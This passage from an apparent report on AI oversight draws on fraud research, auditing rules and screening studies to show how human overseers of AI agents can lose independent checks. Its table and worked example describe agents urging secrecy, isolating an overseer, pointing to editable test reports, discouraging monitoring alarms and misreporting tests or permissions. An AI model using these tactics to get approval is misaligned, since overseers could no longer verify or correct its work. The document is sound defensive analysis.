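Cases have fallen by about 80% since 2021, and UK Finance thinks publicity and on-screen warnings are the likely reason. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the fall may have ended. Lloyds received 4% more reports of police and bank impersonation in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, and 18% more in the second quarter than a year earlier. If the publicity did help, it may have been partly because the message was simple. Customers who know that no bank or police force will ever ask them to move money for safety don't have to judge whether a caller sounds genuine. An organisation could similarly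 tell its overseers to stop and report it if an AI system asks them not to consult a colleague.

### Digital arrest in India

*Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (Frank on Fraud, 2026) describes "digital arrests", in which criminals posing as law enforcement keep a victim on a video call for hours or days. The victim is usually free to leave the room, but believes they must stay on camera and so has little chance to call a relative or a real police station.

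The official figures come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' parliamentary answer *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025); ministry data in ThePrint's *After 465% spike in 2024, MHA data shows digital arrest scams are...* (2026); and a report to the Supreme Court covered in Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). A crore is ten million, and the 2024 loss was about $232 million.

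| Period | Cases | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹91 crore | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹339 crore | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹1,936 crore | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| January–February 2025 | 17,718 | ₹210 crore | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| All of 2025 | 17,264 | ₹644 crore | ThePrint |
| January–August 2026 | Over 21,900 | Over ₹647 crore | Hindustan Times |

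ThePrint reports an 86% fall in cases in 2025, which an official credits partly to awareness campaigns. But the parliamentary answer gives more cases for the first two months of 2025 than ThePrint gives for the whole year. The earlier figures include "related cyber crimes", so much of the fall may come from a narrower definition. The count for the first eight months of 2026 already exceeds the count for all of 2025, so cases are rising again if both figures use the same definition.

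Technical expertise does not guarantee safety. In October 2026, Cobrapost's *Retired Scientist Loses Rs 1.25 Crore To Digital Arrest Scam, 11 Arrested* reported that the victim was a former director in India's ministry for electronics and information technology. The Australian government's Scamwatch service warns that experienced people may be less likely to seek outside input because they are confident in their own judgement. Senior overseers may have the same weakness.

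### How an overseer can lose the check

Each method of blocking a check has a counterpart in oversight, though an AI system may produce it without any plan to deceive.

| Method | What an overseer might see | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A request to keep a change from other staff because it concerns a security flaw | A list, written in advance, of people whom overseers may always consult |
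| Isolation | Private messages to one overseer, who is working alone | A shared queue, with the rota deciding who answers |
| False contact details | A link to a test report in a folder that the agent can edit | Opening the test system from the overseer's own bookmark |
| Warning about the bank | A note that the monitoring tool has been raising false alarms | Asking the person who maintains the tool, and treating alarms as real until they answer |
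| Tiresome checks | A 200-page log with a reassuring summary | Choosing the few claims that matter and checking them at their source |

Relying on false contact details can leave people worse off than having no check at all. Caller ID is a common example, and according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, India has had to block calls from abroad that display Indian mobile numbers. Suppose one in ten of an AI agent's requests is bad, and a genuine check catches 80% of the bad ones and passes all the good ones. A request that passes then has about a 2% chance of being bad. If the agent controls what the check shows, every request passes and the chance stays at 10%, but the overseer acts as if it were 2%.

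Tests that an agent wrote for its own code have a milder version of this problem. The agent may have written them honestly, and they may really pass. But if it misunderstood the task, the code and the tests are likely to share the same mistake.

An agent can also report that a check is impossible or that someone has already done it. The overseer can confirm either claim with someone else. If the agent reports that privacy rules bar anyone from opening the logs, the overseer can ask the company's privacy officer. If it reports that the security team has finished its review, the overseer can ask the team which version it reviewed.

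A less obvious counterpart to the coached lies in safe-account scams occurs when a security team asks an overseer why an agent needs wider access, and the overseer pastes in an explanation that the agent drafted. The team then believes it has heard from a person who understands the request. Overseers should answer such questions in their own words, and say so if they can't.

### When nobody meant to block the check

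Much of this happens for ordinary reasons. Agents write summaries because people want something short, and tests because people ask for them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers build agents to choose how they present their own work, with the details spread across components that can change or disappear. They also cite research in which agents misrepresented their tools' output. Overseers add to the problem when they click the link in a message because it is the nearest one.

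Whatever the agent's reason for discouraging a check, the overseer still needs an independent one before approving the request. The agent's intent matters only afterwards. One useful sign of it is whether the agent discourages checks mainly when they would find something. Suppose staff fully check 100 past requests and find that 20 were bad. If the agent had advised against checking 12 of the 20 bad requests but only 8 of the 80 good ones, that would justify an investigation. It wouldn't prove intent, because difficult tasks may produce both more errors and more checks that really are awkward. A fair comparison would use requests of similar difficulty.

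### The auditors' rule on confirmations

Auditors have detailed rules for getting answers that the company under audit can't shape. In an external confirmation, the auditor asks a third party, such as a bank, what it knows about the company's money or debts. The US rules are in *AS 2310* (2023), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The international standard is ISA 505, and the Australian version, the AUASB's *ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2018), conforms to it.

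Under AS 2310, the auditor selects the items to confirm, sends each request directly to someone who knows the answer, and receives the reply directly. These steps are meant to make it unlikely that anyone intercepts or alters the exchange. Wirecard's false confirmations succeeded because its auditors relied on documents from the company and its trustee.

For an AI agent's work, the overseer would choose which claims to check, put the question to the system or person that holds the answer, and read the reply there. Several of the finer points also carry over:

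- **Who answers.** Auditors must consider any sign that a third party is biased or has a reason to mislead. A second AI agent that has read only the first agent's summary is a poor witness, and another copy of the same model may repeat its mistakes.
- **Where the question goes.** ISA 505 expects auditors to test the validity of at least some addresses before sending anything, and suggests telephoning to check that an emailed reply is genuine. An overseer can take addresses from the company directory.
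- **Replies that take a detour.** If a reply goes to anyone but the auditor, the auditor must ask the third party to send it again directly. Otherwise it counts as no reply. By that standard, test results pasted into an agent's message don't count until the overseer has seen them on the test server.
- **Blank forms.** Third parties sometimes agree to a figure without looking it up. A form that leaves the amount blank makes them find it, though fewer may respond. An overseer can likewise ask a colleague "Which version did you review?" instead of "Did you review version 5?"
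- **Silence.** Some requests ask for a reply only if the third party disagrees. PCAOB rules treat these as much weaker evidence, which is not enough alone. An agent's notice that it will deploy at 5 p.m. unless somebody objects is a request of this kind.
- **Go-betweens.** Auditors may use another firm to carry messages, but not if the company could override that firm's controls. An overseer should not rely on a test server whose settings the agent can change.

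If a confirmation request gets no reply, the US standard requires the auditor to follow up and then look for other evidence. For cash, the auditor might view the account on the bank's own secure website. For money that customers owe, later payments and shipping documents may help. Under ISA 505, if the auditor has decided that only a confirmation is sufficient, other evidence cannot replace it, and the auditor must consider how the missing confirmation affects the audit opinion.

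An overseer whose test server does not respond could try again and then have someone run the tests on a clean machine. If neither works, the overseer has no evidence that the tests pass, however detailed the agent's account is.

Management may also refuse to let the auditor ask third parties for confirmation. According to *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, by the English and Welsh accountants' institute (ICAEW), the auditor must then seek evidence that management's reason is valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and try other procedures. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must tell the people who govern the company. These steps are a good model for responding to an AI agent that says a check is impossible. Luu's coding agent, for example, falsely claimed that it lacked permission to record a video.

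People don't always follow written rules. The US regulator replaced its earlier standard partly because inspections kept finding problems with confirmations (Federal Register, 2023), and some enforcement cases involved auditors who had failed to keep control of the process. These findings suggest building the rule into software where possible, for instance by having the approval screen fetch results straight from the test server. They don't show how much fraud the rule prevents when auditors follow it. The IAASB is also revising the international standard, ISA 505. It discussed a full draft in September 2026 (*Latest On Our Projects*, 2026).

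### A worked example: "all tests pass"

Suppose an agent has changed how an online shop calculates discounts. It reports that all 412 tests pass, that the change affects only the discount calculation, that a named security reviewer has approved it, and that the team could undo it within five minutes. It then asks for approval to deploy.

The overseer first lists the claims, including those the message only implies. A report that the tests pass is little use if the agent weakened the tests, or if a different version is about to be deployed. In this example, the agent cannot alter the test server, the deployment tool, the code repository's history or the decision record. The times are rough guesses.

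| Claim | Rests only on the agent's word? | Cheapest independent channel | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 tests pass | Yes; the agent pasted the results | The test server's own record | 1 |
| The tests are as strict as before (implied) | Yes | The repository's list of tests that the agent changed, deleted or switched off | 3 |
| The tested version is the one going live (implied) | Yes | The version identifiers on the test server and in the deployment tool | 1 |
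| Only the discount code changed | No; the repository lists the changed files | That list | 1 |
| The security reviewer approved it | Yes | The reviewer's entry in the decision record | 1 |
| Customers will get the right discounts (implied) | Yes; the agent wrote the new tests | Five orders worked out by hand from the shop's published terms, then run through the new code | 15 |
| The team can undo the change in five minutes | Yes | A rehearsal on a test copy of the shop | 10 |

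The first five checks should come before the other two because they take only seven minutes in total. If one fails, the overseer can send the request back without taking another 25 minutes. The order of the last two should depend on how likely each is to find a fault per minute. If the hand-worked orders reveal a fault in one request in 10 and the rehearsal in one in 50, the orders should come first even though they take longer.

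Suppose an agent reports that 412 tests passed, but the test server's record shows that 398 passed and 14 did not run. The agent may have just summarized carelessly, but the overseer now has to find out whether any of the 14 matter to the change. The overseer should ask whoever maintains those tests rather than the agent, whose explanation would be another claim to check.

Thirty-two minutes is too long to spend on every small change. Software could make most of the quick comparisons automatically and show the results beside each request. The organisation could then keep the hand-worked orders and the rehearsal for high-stakes changes.

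### When no independent channel exists

Overseers can't check some claims against an outside source. For example, an agent might report that it tried an alternative design and found it slower, when nobody kept a record of the trial. If the overseer asked for more detail, that detail would also come from the agent, so it wouldn't independently confirm the claim.

An agent can often repeat its work, which is rarely practical in an audit. The organisation can have it rerun the trial on a machine that logs every step in a record the agent can't edit. This takes some computing time but little of the overseer's time, and it provides the missing channel for verification. The rerun shows whether the result holds up, but not whether the first trial took place.

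Other claims are about the future, such as a promise that the new discount code will work for real customers. The overseer can limit the loss if such a claim is wrong. If a fault would lose £50,000 a day across the whole shop, releasing the change to 1% of customers for a day would put about £500 at risk. Someone other than the agent should choose the customers and run the monitoring, so that the results are independent evidence for the next decision.

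If the work can't be repeated and the risk can't be limited, the overseer should refuse the request and record which claim nobody could verify. A manager may still decide that the benefit justifies the risk and approve the request. The approval should include the manager's name and state that the claim is unverified.

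## Which victim risk factors carry over to overseers

The protections described so far treat overseers as interchangeable, but people differ in how readily they believe a story or skip a check. An organisation can't use much of the research on fraud victims to choose safe overseers, because that research doesn't separate how often people encounter fraud attempts from how often those attempts succeed.

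### Separating exposure from yielding

Suppose every attempt at fraud has a 2% chance of succeeding, whoever the target is. Someone targeted 10 times in a year has an 18% chance of losing money at least once, and someone targeted 50 times has a 64% chance. A researcher comparing victims with non-victims would find that victims answer more calls and enter more prize draws, and might wrongly conclude that such people are easier to fool.

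One way to avoid this mistake is to ask people first whether they faced a fraud attempt, and then whether they lost money. *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey that did this in 36,202 Chinese households. About 58.6% had faced at least one attempt in the past year, and 6.05% of those had lost money, or 3.5% of all households.

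Younger people were more likely to have encountered fraud, but among people who had encountered it, those who lost money were older on average. Both differences were tiny, with age accounting for about 1% of the variation in exposure and 0.2% of the variation in losses. Households with more assets, income and debt encountered more fraud, but once they had encountered it, their finances made no significant difference to whether they lost money.

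The team then gave a computer model 150 facts about each household. If one household in a pair had encountered fraud and the other hadn't, the model would correctly identify which was which about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both had encountered fraud but only one had lost money, it would be right about 58% of the time. The survey contained few psychological measures, so better questions might improve the second figure.

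People can report only the fraud attempts they noticed, so these surveys count someone who never discovers a fraud as neither exposed nor defrauded. The surveys also measure how often attempts succeed, which is not quite susceptibility, because nobody tested whether the same people would accept the same offers in neutral wording.

An organisation's own records can easily make an overseer who is targeted more often look easier to manipulate. Suppose one overseer receives 20 manipulative requests in a month and approves four, while a colleague receives four and approves two. The first made twice as many mistakes but approved only a fifth of the requests, while the second approved half. Because the second overseer received only four requests, the difference between these rates is mostly luck.

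### A survey of known victims

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors on the Frequency*, surveyed people from households where someone had certainly paid a fraudster. US postal inspectors supplied 4,081 return addresses from payments they had intercepted on the way to fraudulent schemes. The researchers received 934 completed surveys and analysed the 823 from people aged 60 or over. They asked how often each person had paid in response to any of five kinds of fraud in the past year.

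The last column of the table shows the published effects rescaled to one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people in a sample differ.

| Factor | Difference in reported incidents | Difference for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risky routines, such as answering unknown callers and entering prize draws | +44% per point on a four-point scale | +26% |
| Loneliness | +46% per point on a three-point scale | +26% |
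| Willingness to take financial risks | +14% per point on a five-point scale | +19% |
| Buying both lottery and scratch-off tickets, against neither | +50% | +18% |
| Being unable to find $2,000 in an emergency | +30% | Yes-or-no question |
| Being active online | −14% per point on a four-point scale | −12% |
| Age, living with others, contact with friends and family, asking for financial advice | No significant difference | |

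Together, all the measured factors, including income and education, explained 23% of the variation between people. Everyone in the sample came from a victim's household, so the results mostly show what separates frequent victims from occasional ones.

More than a third of these respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some may have felt ashamed, forgotten, or still believed in the prize, and in some cases someone else in the household may have sent the money. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, therefore compared the answers with the payments that postal inspectors had observed. Buying lottery tickets and being willing to take financial risks were associated with more incidents in both records. Loneliness and risky routines were associated only with more self-reported incidents. Being female and having less social contact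 were associated only with more observed incidents.

Lonely people may be more willing to report a loss, or they may lose more by phone or online, which the postal record doesn't cover. Either way, the two factors that appear in both records have stronger support.

### Exposure

Exposure transfers most directly, since more manipulative requests mean more chances of a wrong approval. The habits behind it transfer less well, because an overseer has to read the requests and can't ignore them the way a member of the public can ignore an unknown call. The nearest equivalents are probably the length of the queue and the number of ways an agent can reach a person, such as a chat window, email and code comments. The organisation sets both. Agents may also target some overseers more than others, since the chatbots trained on simulated users learned to single out the gullible ones.

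Part of what looks like weakness in investors is probably greater exposure to fraud. In *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020), Deliema, Shadel and colleagues compared fraud victims with ordinary investors. The victims more often traded shares and bought investments through unsolicited calls, emails or "free lunch" seminars. Someone who attends ten such seminars will hear more fraudulent offers than someone who attends one, even if both are equally good at judging them.

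### Temporary state

Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A Moment's Notice*, surveyed 3,280 American adults for AARP, an organisation for older people. Of these, 1,085 had lost money to a scam. The victims reported stronger emotional arousal and an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for non-victims. They had also encountered 58% more frauds. Stress may have weakened their judgement, or the same events may have increased their exposure, for example if someone who lost a job answered dozens of online advertisements. The fraud may also have caused some of the stress.

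The computer-game experiment by Kircanski and colleagues gives better evidence on arousal, though it measured only intentions to buy. For overseers, the most likely equivalents of a stressful life event are a system failure, an approaching release or a dispute with a manager.

Fatigue carries over directly, since Mitchell and colleagues describe it in people who approve agents' requests. But they give no effect sizes, so an organisation can't calculate from their paper how many hours of approving are too many.

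A calm temperament may not help much if the other party creates the emotion. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, interviewed 71 Chinese victims, who described finding the caller credible, then being driven between fear and hope, then struggling to stop. People reconstruct such stories afterwards, so hindsight may partly explain the neat order.

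### Traits and personal circumstances

Fraud research provides good evidence that people with a taste for risk are more likely to be defrauded, but overseers rarely stake their own money. The relevant trait for them is probably willingness to risk someone else's money, which depends partly on what their employer rewards. Buying lottery tickets has no obvious counterpart in an overseer's work.

The evidence on impulsiveness is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared 409 defrauded university students with 409 others. The defrauded students had poorer self-control and more trouble managing their emotions, but the most consistent differences after statistical adjustment were in gullibility and in how much they cared about finding the truth. They filled in the questionnaires after the fraud, and people who have just been fooled may well rate themselves as gullible. *Financial Fraud Victimization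 Among Young Adults in Taiwan*, by Yeh, Lin and colleagues, also linked being defrauded to poorer working memory and inhibition. Neither result shows that impulsive people approve more bad requests at work, where a fixed procedure may restrain them.

Overconfidence seems more likely to carry over to overseers. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) summarises a Japanese comparison in which older victims of impersonation fraud were overconfident about resisting fraud and quick to answer callers. An overseer who feels immune to manipulation has little reason to open the logs. But here too, participants answered questions after the fraud, and the study covered only older adults.

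People's general beliefs about the world weakly predict whether they lose money to scams. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Exposed to Scams*, surveyed 3,087 Americans, 19% of whom reported losing money to a scam in the past year. After adjustment for age, income and other basic characteristics, the rate was 21% among those who most strongly saw wealth as a contest with winners and losers, and 14% among those who saw it that way least. The rates were the same for those who believed most and least strongly that the world is unfair. However, being scammed could itself cause either belief.

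Deference to authority showed no relationship with losses, which is surprising because so many fraudsters impersonate officials. Yet *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that, among people scammers had targeted, those who thought the fraudster seemed official were more likely to lose money. Perhaps a convincing disguise works on deferential and sceptical people alike. For an overseer, the equivalent would be a request that appears to come from the security team, and the remedy would be to control who can produce such a request rather than to recruit sceptics.

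Age is the most studied trait but among the least useful. Yang and colleagues found no consensus on whether older people are easier to defraud. *Exposed to Scams* (2019), by DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, covered 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam, and those who lost money were two or three years younger than those who ignored the scam. But *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), which used fraudsters' records of 1.33 million people who had paid in mail scams, found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to be defrauded again than those in their 50s. Fraudsters may also have written to the older victims more often. Cognitive decline could raise the risk at any age, but we can learn little about working overseers from studies of decline in retired people.

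### Loneliness and financial need at work

In the 2019 survey, people who lost money scored 4.5 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, and those who didn't scored 4.0. An overseer may have a full social life and still spend all day alone with one AI system. If loneliness matters because nobody else hears about the offer, working alone should carry a similar risk. If it matters because lonely people want the fraudster's friendship, the risk would be smaller in most oversight jobs.

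The evidence leans towards the first explanation. Known victims who lived with others or often saw friends and family reported about as many incidents as those who didn't. But in the 2019 survey, among people who engaged with a scammer, those who didn't discuss the offer with anyone were more likely to lose money. Friends and family seem to protect people only if they hear about the offer. Moving a lone overseer into a busy office would therefore do little unless colleagues could also see the requests.

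Asking for advice does not reliably protect people either. Among known victims, those who regularly sought financial input from people they trusted had no fewer incidents. In a smaller analysis limited to people with no missing answers, each step up the advice-seeking scale was associated with 14% more incidents. The advisers may have recommended bad schemes, or people in trouble may ask for more advice.

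The 2019 survey showed a similar gap in financial need. Among people who lost money, 38% doubted that they could find $2,000 within a month, against 20% of the rest, although the loss itself may have left some of them short of money. In the 2022 analysis, people short of money were more likely to lose money to scams that promised a reward, but less likely to respond to threats.

For overseers, the equivalent of debt is probably depending on the system to get their own work done. A manager whose team can't meet its deadline without the agent has a reason to believe good news, much as a debtor does. Lasse Collin's need for help with XZ Utils is one real case, but nobody has measured how much this kind of dependence increases mistaken approvals.

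### Having heard of the scam

Prior knowledge of a scam has the largest effect in this group of studies. In the 2019 survey, 9% of people who had already heard of the particular scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. The 2022 analysis, apparently of the same survey, put the reduction in vulnerability at up to 86% after adjusting for other factors.

The survey may overstate how much knowledge protects people, because everyone in it had chosen to report a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. People who lose money have an obvious reason to complain, but those who ignored a scam and still reported it are probably unusually alert and well informed.

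Knowing about one kind of fraud may not help with another. In *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud*, Başaran Şahin, Valdes and colleagues (2026) asked 1,509 adults to list the frauds they knew. Those who mentioned threats were less likely to have lost money, while those who mentioned identity fraud or consumer scams were more likely to have been targeted. Some had presumably learned about a fraud by being targeted with it.

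Overseers should benefit from hearing about a specific tactic, such as a one-sided case for a defensible choice, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI systems. They also need to believe that they can counter it. *When awareness is not enough* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 765 Chinese students and found that awareness of the threat and confidence in handling it were separately linked to careful behaviour. Awareness did not significantly predict confidence. The students reported their own behaviour, so the study can't show whether awareness or confidence stopped a fraud.

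### Does expertise protect?

The fraud evidence is mixed on whether even simple financial knowledge protects people, although many organisations assume that an expert is a safe overseer. In the 2019 survey, people who ignored the scam averaged 3.3 correct answers to five finance questions, those who engaged without losing money averaged 3.0, and those who lost money averaged 2.7. Two earlier studies of investment fraud found instead that victims knew more about finance than other people did. These results may not conflict, because investment fraud made up less than 2% of the 2019 sample.

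Exposure could explain much of the difference. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* reports that financially literate investors traded more often than overconfident ones and held more of their money in shares. People who trade more will meet more bad deals. The 2022 analysis held exposure roughly constant by looking only at people whom fraudsters had targeted. Among them, financial literacy went with a lower chance of losing money to scams that promised a reward. A college education and a higher income still went with a higher chance, and in scams built on threats, so did a high opinion of one's own financial competence. Knowledge itself therefore seems to help somewhat, but the confidence and status that often accompany it don't.

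Experts can also rely too much on machines that aren't designed to deceive them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that experts are especially likely to do this just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. They also draw on the "irony of automation", described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983: the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. An expert overseer may therefore become less expert over time. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't estimate how large these effects are. Expertise also gave no clear protection in Anthropic's trial with analysts.

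Expertise still helps an overseer. A network engineer reading a request to change a firewall can see that the new rule opens more than the task needs, which a novice would miss. But the engineer has to check the decision record to find out whether the security team approved the change. Expertise is most useful when it helps the overseer choose which claims to check, but it becomes a risk when the overseer checks only familiar things, as the SEC's examiners did when they looked for front-running at Madoff's firm.

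### Verdicts for overseers

The fraud studies were of members of the public, so the conclusions below about overseers are inferences. Fatigue is the exception, because researchers have described it directly in overseers.

| Factor | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts met | Carries over | Each attempt is another chance of a wrong approval |
| Risky routines | Altered form | Overseers must read requests, so queue length and open channels matter instead |
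| Stress and arousal | Altered form | Incidents and deadlines replace personal crises; the size of the effect is unknown |
| Fatigue | Carries over | Approval fatigue is the same problem, though without a measured effect |
| Taste for risk | Altered form | The overseer usually risks other people's money |
| Lottery playing | Does not carry over | It has no counterpart in the work |
| Impulsiveness | Unknown | The evidence comes from after the fraud, and procedures may limit its effect |
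| Overconfidence | Carries over | People who feel immune have less reason to check |
| Zero-sum and unfair-world beliefs | Unknown | Being defrauded may have caused the beliefs |
| Deference to authority | Unknown | General deference did not predict losses, but an official appearance did |
| Loneliness | Altered form | Working alone with one system also means that nobody else hears the request |
| Financial need | Altered form | Dependence on the system for one's output gives a similar reason to believe it |
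| Age | Does not carry over | Its effects are small and point in different directions |
| Cognitive decline | Unknown | Studies of older victims say little about people fit to work |
| Having heard of the tactic | Carries over | It should help with known tactics, less with new ones |
| Financial literacy | Altered form | Its counterpart is knowing the subject of the request |
| Professional expertise | Altered form | It exposes some errors but cannot confirm what happened elsewhere |

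### The objection that this blames victims

Listing victims' traits can suggest that they brought the loss on themselves, as many people already think. In the 2019 survey, 43% of those who had ignored a scam and 36% of those who had lost money considered victims gullible. Nearly a third of those who had lost money thought victims were probably at fault. In an earlier survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, 47% of victims blamed themselves.

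Blame is unkind, and it also does practical harm because people who expect it keep quiet. An overseer who fears being permanently labelled "susceptible" has a strong reason to hide a wrong approval. If the mistake stays hidden, the organisation loses its chance to stop the next attempt.

The usual reply is that researchers should study situations, which are easier to change than people. Hanoch, Wood and colleagues make this case in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (2026), a review of the field. As quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, they urge researchers to "move beyond static profiles" and study how people, settings and technology combine to create opportunities for fraud.

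In the 2019 survey, 47% of people who reported an online purchase scam had lost money to it, compared with only 3% for false tax demands. The figure was 53% for scams that began on social media and 11% for those that began with a phone call. Few personal differences in the survey were associated with gaps nearly that large. Some of the gap must reflect who encounters each scam and who reports it, but a fraud's design clearly matters a great deal.

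The reply goes too far if it means ignoring personal differences. DeLiema and colleagues conclude from their survey of known victims that lonely and financially fragile people need more safeguards, and providing those requires knowing who these people are. Knowing which overseers are more vulnerable can likewise justify giving them more support or a shorter queue. But the organisation is blaming the overseer if it treats a wrong approval as proof of a personal defect and leaves the queue unchanged.

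### Choosing and excluding overseers

Screening out risky people would work badly with evidence like what we have now. The results of Xu and colleagues imply that their model flagged about 55% of the households that lost money to fraud and 40% of those that encountered fraud but lost nothing. Suppose 100 people apply to be overseers and six of them would yield to a manipulative request. A similarly accurate screen would reject about 41 applicants, including only three of the six who would yield. About 4.5% of the accepted applicants would yield, compared with 6% of all applicants. A test designed for overseers could do better, but it would have to do much better to justify turning away so many suitable people.

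Screening overseers by age, health or loneliness would also be unfair, and some of it would be illegal in many countries. Job titles and years of experience are lawful criteria, but they are weak evidence that someone can resist manipulation. It makes more sense to ask whether candidates know the subject well enough to identify the claims that matter, and whether they can name the independent record that would settle each one.

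The case for excluding people from particular decisions is stronger. Someone should not approve an agent's riskiest requests if their bonus or deadline depends on its work, if they are at the end of a long shift, or if they are the only person who has dealt with that agent for months. These exclusions don't imply that the person is gullible. An engineer who shouldn't approve a release at the end of a 12-hour shift may be the best person to review it the next morning.

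## Choosing a test of overseer susceptibility

Personal traits are a poor guide to who will approve a bad request, so an organisation has to test its overseers on actual requests. It can ask them questions, hide test cases in their ordinary work, stage a complete attempt at deception, or run an experiment that randomises the wording of each case. Only the experiment measures susceptibility itself, because it compares manipulated cases with the same cases in neutral wording. The other designs are often cheaper or more realistic, and answer other useful questions.

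### Questionnaires

A questionnaire requires little beyond the time people take to fill it in. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, had people read six scam scenarios, such as a sweepstakes win and a Medicare phishing message, and rate the credibility of each from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 scored no points, 2 to 4 scored one point, and anything higher scored two, so totals ranged from 0 for the least vulnerable to 12 for the most. Because all six scenarios were scams, someone who disbelieves everything would score 0. An overseer like that would also block every genuine request, so a version for overseers should include some genuine requests.

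Self-reports can also mislead, as DeLiema and colleagues found with fraud victims. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a gap between confidence and performance in people overseeing a coding agent. Each of their 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks don't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

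Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when each person's ratings were compared with one another. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally rated themselves higher did not reliably check more than others. An organisation could therefore ask overseers which of today's approvals they checked least, but it shouldn't rank overseers by how careful they think they are.

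Questionnaires are better for finding out what people know. They can show, without an experiment, that an overseer doesn't know which record would settle a claim about a test result and needs to learn it.

### Seeded cases in ordinary work

Many airports plant test cases with software called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these pictures.

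One way to test overseers is to put requests with known faults in their normal queue and have the software block the actions whatever they decide. The test measures how many bad requests overseers approve under their real workload, fatigue and interruptions, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. If the requests are plainly worded, it measures ordinary error and automation bias rather than susceptibility to manipulation. Most of the work is writing realistic cases and replacing those that overseers come to recognise.

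This design misleads mainly when the test cases are unrealistic. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, 34% of the images appeared to have a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. This was true of 65% of the images in which the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, and 8% of those in which it had used a bag. Screeners who learn what test images look like can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Overseers could similarly recognize seeded requests that name a project nobody has heard of or always arrive on a Monday. Changing one important detail in a genuine old request should produce a more convincing case.

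The timing of a seeded case also matters. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's initial code for the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is very uncertain. Still, an organisation that seeds a case the day after a publicised error may find its overseers unusually alert, a problem that random timing avoids.

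Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. By then they had seen the results of their first three solutions and had practiced more. A rising score on repeated tests may therefore mean that overseers have learned to expect tests.

### Why people miss rare problems

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that nothing is there.

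*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people become less able to tell a target from a harmless object when targets are rare, or instead demand more evidence before they report one. The evidence people demanded shifted greatly, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller.

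Suppose an overseer questions 80% of bad requests and 20% of good ones. After months in which nearly every request is fine, they question 60% of the bad ones and 8% of the good ones. On the usual statistical model, the overseer can still tell good requests from bad equally well but has become more reluctant to object. An organisation that counted only misses might train this person to spot bad requests, which would not address the reluctance. It should therefore also record how often overseers question good requests.

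Laboratory tests usually make overseers look better than they are, because so many of the test items are faulty. Four of the six tasks in the coding study had a defect, and participants still missed most of the silent defects. They might miss an even larger share in a job where one request in 1,000 is bad. But research on how rarity affects detection has mostly used pictures, letters and shapes, so the size of the effect for written requests is unknown.

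Seeding also makes bad requests more common. If an overseer handles 200 requests a week and one in 1,000 is bad, adding two seeded cases a week makes bad requests about 11 times as common. The resulting score is a fair measure of the overseer's work while seeding continues, but may be too optimistic once seeding stops.

There is limited evidence that seeded cases keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserting cases with known answers did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Seeded cases are therefore easier to justify for measuring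 detection than for improving it.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because almost all of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Overseers could instead get feedback only on seeded cases.

### Simulated attempts

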